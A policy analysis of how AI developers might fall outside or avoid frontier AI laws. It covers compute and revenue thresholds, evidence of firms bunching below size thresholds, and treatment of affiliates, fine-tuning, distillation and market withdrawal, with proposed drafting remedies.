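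Drafters should distinguish companies that deliberately avoid the law from those that fall outside it for other reasons, because an anti-avoidance clause covers only the first group. The difference is hard to see from outside. A developer may have stopped a training run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP because its lawyers asked it to, or because the money ran out.

There are four main kinds of gap, and an organisation can fall into any of them innocently:

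- It stays just under a line.
- It divides an activity among affiliates, so that no single company crosses the line.
- It builds on a model that another company trained, and so does little of the counted work itself.
- It keeps a product out of a strict jurisdiction.

### What firms do near a size threshold

Some of the best evidence comes from France, where several labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. A firm that reaches 50 must fund a works council, set up a health and safety committee and report its employment contracts to the government every month. Collective dismissals also become more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses French tax records from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers.

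In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulges just below 50 employees and then drops sharply. The United States has no such pattern at 50. French firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12 percent did so from one year to the next, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of firms with 52. Firms just below 50 employees were unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some of them would otherwise have grown.

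The study estimated that the duties work like a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In its model, firms that would otherwise have had between 50 and about 59 employees stay below 50, so the effect reaches roughly 20 percent above the threshold. If AI developers behaved the same way at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would hold back only runs of up to about 1.2 × 10²⁶. Compute for leading models doubles every six months, so they would pass through that range in about seven weeks. The comparison is loose, because an AI developer's compliance costs are very different from a French manufacturer's, but it suggests that keeping training runs just under the threshold is not the most serious gap.

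Substitution is more worrying. French firms with just under 50 employees worked their staff longer hours and invested more per worker, so they produced more without increasing the headcount that determines their legal obligations. An AI developer could similarly spend more on inference or better data and get a more capable model with the same training compute.

Under-reporting may explain part of the bulge in French firms at 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that a significant proportion of firms deliberately report fewer staff than they have. Whether a firm meets its duties seems to depend on how many staff it declares rather than how many it employs. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating mattered much, because the state employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms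 with ten or more employees, and because they saw no reason for a cheating firm to misreport its hours or investment as well.

The point about investment is weaker than it looks, because a firm that reports its true investment but leaves out three workers also appears to invest more per worker. If under-reporting is common, the labour laws do less economic damage than Garicano and colleagues calculated (3.4 percent of GDP in their main estimate), because some firms that appear to have stayed small did grow. But the scope rule is also less effective than it seems, because firms above the size threshold are escaping their duties.

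American banks also bunch just below regulatory size thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run yearly stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and to set up a risk committee with independent directors. Banks above $50 billion also faced extra capital requirements and had to write a yearly plan for their own orderly closure. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used 19 years of bank reports to compare the distribution of bank sizes before and after the act, and estimated the cost of these duties from the bunching. The costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. Legislators could consider this when companies cite cost as a reason to raise a threshold, as opponents of SB 53 did.

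### What is known about AI developers

No public evidence shows AI developers clustering below a threshold. The method used in France would hardly work for them because it needs thousands of firms, whereas Epoch AI has counted between 18 and 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders' estimates of a model's compute can also be wrong by more than the width of any cluster. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) noted that few companies had publicly disclosed crossing 10²⁶ FLOP. This could mean that some are staying below the threshold to avoid regulation, but companies also keep such figures from their competitors.

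The clearest cases of capable models below a compute threshold seem to have fallen there without developers trying to avoid it. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the EU's threshold in 2024, before that threshold brought any duties. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to its co-founder. Nothing in that disclosure suggests the company sized them to avoid state reports, and Anthropic has itself proposed a federal threshold ten times lower.

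The evidence that companies withhold products is stronger. Meta's licence for the vision models in its Llama 3.2 family, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Even this is poor evidence about scope rules, because Meta's main objection at the time was to European data-protection law.

The case for closing these gaps rests on how banks and manufacturers have behaved, and on how easily the rules could miss a dangerous model by accident. These reasons justify remedies that impose little burden, but a more burdensome remedy needs a stronger reason.

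### Counting affiliates and training stages together

The American state laws count the revenue of a developer's parent and of sister companies under the same control, so a developer cannot avoid the $500 million threshold by booking its sales through another company in its group.

The difficult cases depend on what "control" means, which neither California's nor New York's act defines. Suppose a cloud company owns 40 percent of Aster, supplies all its chips and appoints two of its seven directors. Aster would immediately become a large frontier developer if that amounts to control, and would otherwise keep its lighter duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or who did in the previous five years. That list would help officials judge such a case, but Aster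 would file it only if it already counted as large.

Counting affiliates' revenue can also give unreasonable results. If an investment fund controls a small AI laboratory and a chain of dental clinics with $600 million in revenue, the laboratory takes on the heavier duties as soon as it trains a frontier model, though the clinics' money may never reach it. A drafter could exempt a laboratory that shows its sister companies neither fund nor supply it. The exemption would need careful wording, because developers with wealthy parent companies would try to use it.

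The state laws count affiliates' revenue together, but they do not clearly do the same for compute. Suppose one subsidiary of Birch pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold. But California and New York define a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed it, and neither subsidiary has used that much. New York closes this gap by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's act has no such definition, so its attorney general would have to argue that Birch as a whole had trained the model.

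Within a single company, cumulative counting prevents a developer from splitting one large run into several small ones. It also means that a model can become a frontier model after its release. A developer might release a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then improve it with three rounds of reinforcement learning at 5 × 10²⁴ each. The third round takes the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, which makes it a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers that this can happen. They need a running total for each model, which is easy to keep from the start but may be hard to reconstruct later.

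The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider cannot restart the count by calling an update a new model.

### Making it less worthwhile to stay just under

Some French firms stay just below 50 employees, partly because so many duties begin at that size. At 10 employees, firms must start paying social security contributions monthly and a higher training tax, but Garicano and colleagues estimated that these duties cost almost nothing per worker. If a legislature spreads duties across several thresholds, developers have less reason to stay just below any one of them. The lower tier in the state laws already does some of this.

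The under-reporting in France suggests that a legislature could also require a one-page statement of compute from every developer above, say, a third of the threshold. Currently, a developer that puts its total at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP sends the three states nothing, so no official sees the figure or how the developer calculated it. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the requirement would probably cover a few dozen models, and a developer that lied would be making a false statement to the government instead of just staying silent.

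Revenue needs different treatment because it goes up and down. Suppose a developer earns $520 million in 2027, $480 million in 2028 and $530 million in 2029. California uses the previous year's revenue, so the developer is a large frontier developer in 2028, drops out in 2029 and returns in 2030. It could also drop out deliberately by sending a few large invoices in January instead of December.

Under the EU's standard definition of small and medium-sized companies, set out in a 2003 Commission recommendation and used by NIS2, a company gains or loses that status only if it is past the limit in two consecutive accounting years. A single unusual year therefore has no effect, and a company would have to depress its figures for two years running to benefit.

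AI law should copy this rule's wait before duties end, but not its wait before they begin. Two years would be far too slow for a start-up whose revenue goes from nothing to $3 billion in a year. The Digital Services Act already delays the end of duties by keeping a platform on its list until its user numbers have stayed below the threshold for a full year. Companies that are really shrinking would have to pay for a framework and an audit for another year, when they can least afford it. An authority could release them early if they have stopped running their frontier models.

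### Building on someone else's model

Many companies download or rent a model and train it further. If every such change made the company a provider, a hospital that trained a model further on its own discharge letters would need a copyright policy and technical documentation. But if no change did, a company could make a strong model much more dangerous without taking on any of a provider's obligations.

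The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, it checks whether the modification used more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, which is more than one-third of the original compute, becomes a provider. Because the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties. A company that uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP does not become a provider, although it has used more compute than the EU's threshold for a whole new model.

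The cutoff depends on the original model because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. If the modifier doesn't know how much compute training the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses one-third of its own thresholds instead.

| Original model | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ |
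| Unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Unknown, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² |

A modification using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore fall well below the threshold in the first row but above the one in the third. When developers keep their compute secret, their customers can end up with duties they wouldn't otherwise have.

In most cases the threshold is very high. A company would have to train Llama 3.1 on roughly 5 trillion more tokens to reach a third of the model's original training compute. Fine-tuning the model on a company's documents would take a tiny fraction of that. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the criterion today and calls it primarily forward-looking.

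The rule spares small modifiers from obligations, but it does little to catch dangerous modifications. If the virology company had started from a strong downloaded model, it could have given the model expert knowledge of pathogens with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that the model's abilities had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only an indicator. But its guidelines are not binding, and the company would have had no warning.

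The state laws have no equivalent rule, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered. California and New York require that the person itself has used enough compute, which makes it more likely that a small modifier is exempt. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lacks that wording, so a small modifier's status is less certain there.

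The same requirement leaves a gap when two unrelated companies train a model in turn. If one uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other adds 5 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but neither has used 10²⁶ itself. On the natural reading, neither has to publish a report on the model. A drafter could fix this by making the last company to add a substantial share of the compute responsible for the total, much as the EU does.

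### Derived models and models that change hands

A small model trained to imitate a larger one (a "distilled" model) can also stay below a compute threshold, because even the EU does not count the larger model's compute toward the total.

To close this gap, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) extended "frontier model" to any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed this clause, and neither California nor Illinois has a similar one.

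The distillation clause would have covered less than it seemed to, because the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A company that spent $6 million on imitating a rival's model would have made a frontier model but had no duties. The clause mainly covered the small models of companies that were already large. This was still useful, because a large developer's most widely used model may be a distilled one.

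The legislature would have had to drop the spending condition to reach small imitators, and the definition would then have been too broad. It covered any supervised training of a smaller model on a larger model's output that gave the smaller model similar abilities. Many researchers train models on answers from commercial chatbots, and web text now contains so much AI output that a developer may train on it unknowingly. The $5 million floor would have exempted most university groups but not a well-funded non-profit laboratory.

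New York separately protects many researchers by exempting university research, including a public-private partnership called Empire AI. California has no such exemption. An exemption can also become a gap if a company moves a training run to a university partner. New York limits this risk by exempting universities only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research, so a model built for sale would not qualify.

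The 2025 text also made the buyer take over a developer's duties when the developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model. The amended act defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model, so a buyer that trained nothing appears to have no duties. A large developer must renew its filing when ownership of a model changes, so officials at least learn of the sale. Restoring the old clause would burden almost no one, because a company that buys a frontier model outright can be expected to ask what duties come with it.

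### Keeping a product out

A developer can avoid the EU's duties by not selling there. This is acceptable for some risks, since a chatbot that Europeans do not use cannot give them bad medical advice. But an attacker elsewhere can still use the model against a European hospital, and no EU scope rule can prevent that.

A drafter can close the gap left by indirect sales. Suppose a developer outside the EU sells a model to an app company, which builds it into a product for European customers. The European Commission treats the model as having entered the EU market with the app, and the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. In that case, the app company becomes the provider.

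This means that someone always has the duties, but it may be a firm of fifteen people that cannot see the model's weights or training data, and so could hardly document the model, let alone assess its systemic risk. The rule probably works as a deterrent, since a sensible app company will choose another model after reading the licence, but a company that doesn't read it will be in breach without knowing.

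### Clauses for the cases nobody foresaw

Specific clauses cannot anticipate everything, so some laws add a general ban on evasion. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies to split their services to get round the act's numerical thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does so. A similar clause in an AI law would cover a developer that split a training run among unrelated contractors. It would burden honest companies little, but officials would have to prove a developer's motive, and it can nearly always find a technical reason for stopping a run early.

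Narrow definitions can also close gaps in exemptions. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Because a company might call a commercial product open to qualify, the European Commission refuses the exemption if the licence requires special permission above a certain number of users, or if people can use the model only on a website that shows them advertisements. It also treats collecting personal data as a form of payment, except where the provider needs the data purely for security.

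Of the remedies here, only a reserve power to designate works equally well against developers who deliberately avoid the rules and those who fall outside them by accident, because the authority has to show what the model can do, not what its developer intended. The European Commission has this power for general-purpose models. No American state has a comparable power. New York's new office can add reporting requirements for developers that the act covers, but the act does not let it designate a developer that falls outside the definitions.

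The power to designate organisations below the line creates uncertainty for all of them. A small company and its investors must wonder whether it should prepare for duties that will probably never come. A legislature can reduce this uncertainty by listing the grounds for designation and starting the duties only after notice, as the EU does. It could also limit the power to models that give expert help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, and drop the requirement that the model be general-purpose. The power would then cover the virology company but not a firm with a translation tool.
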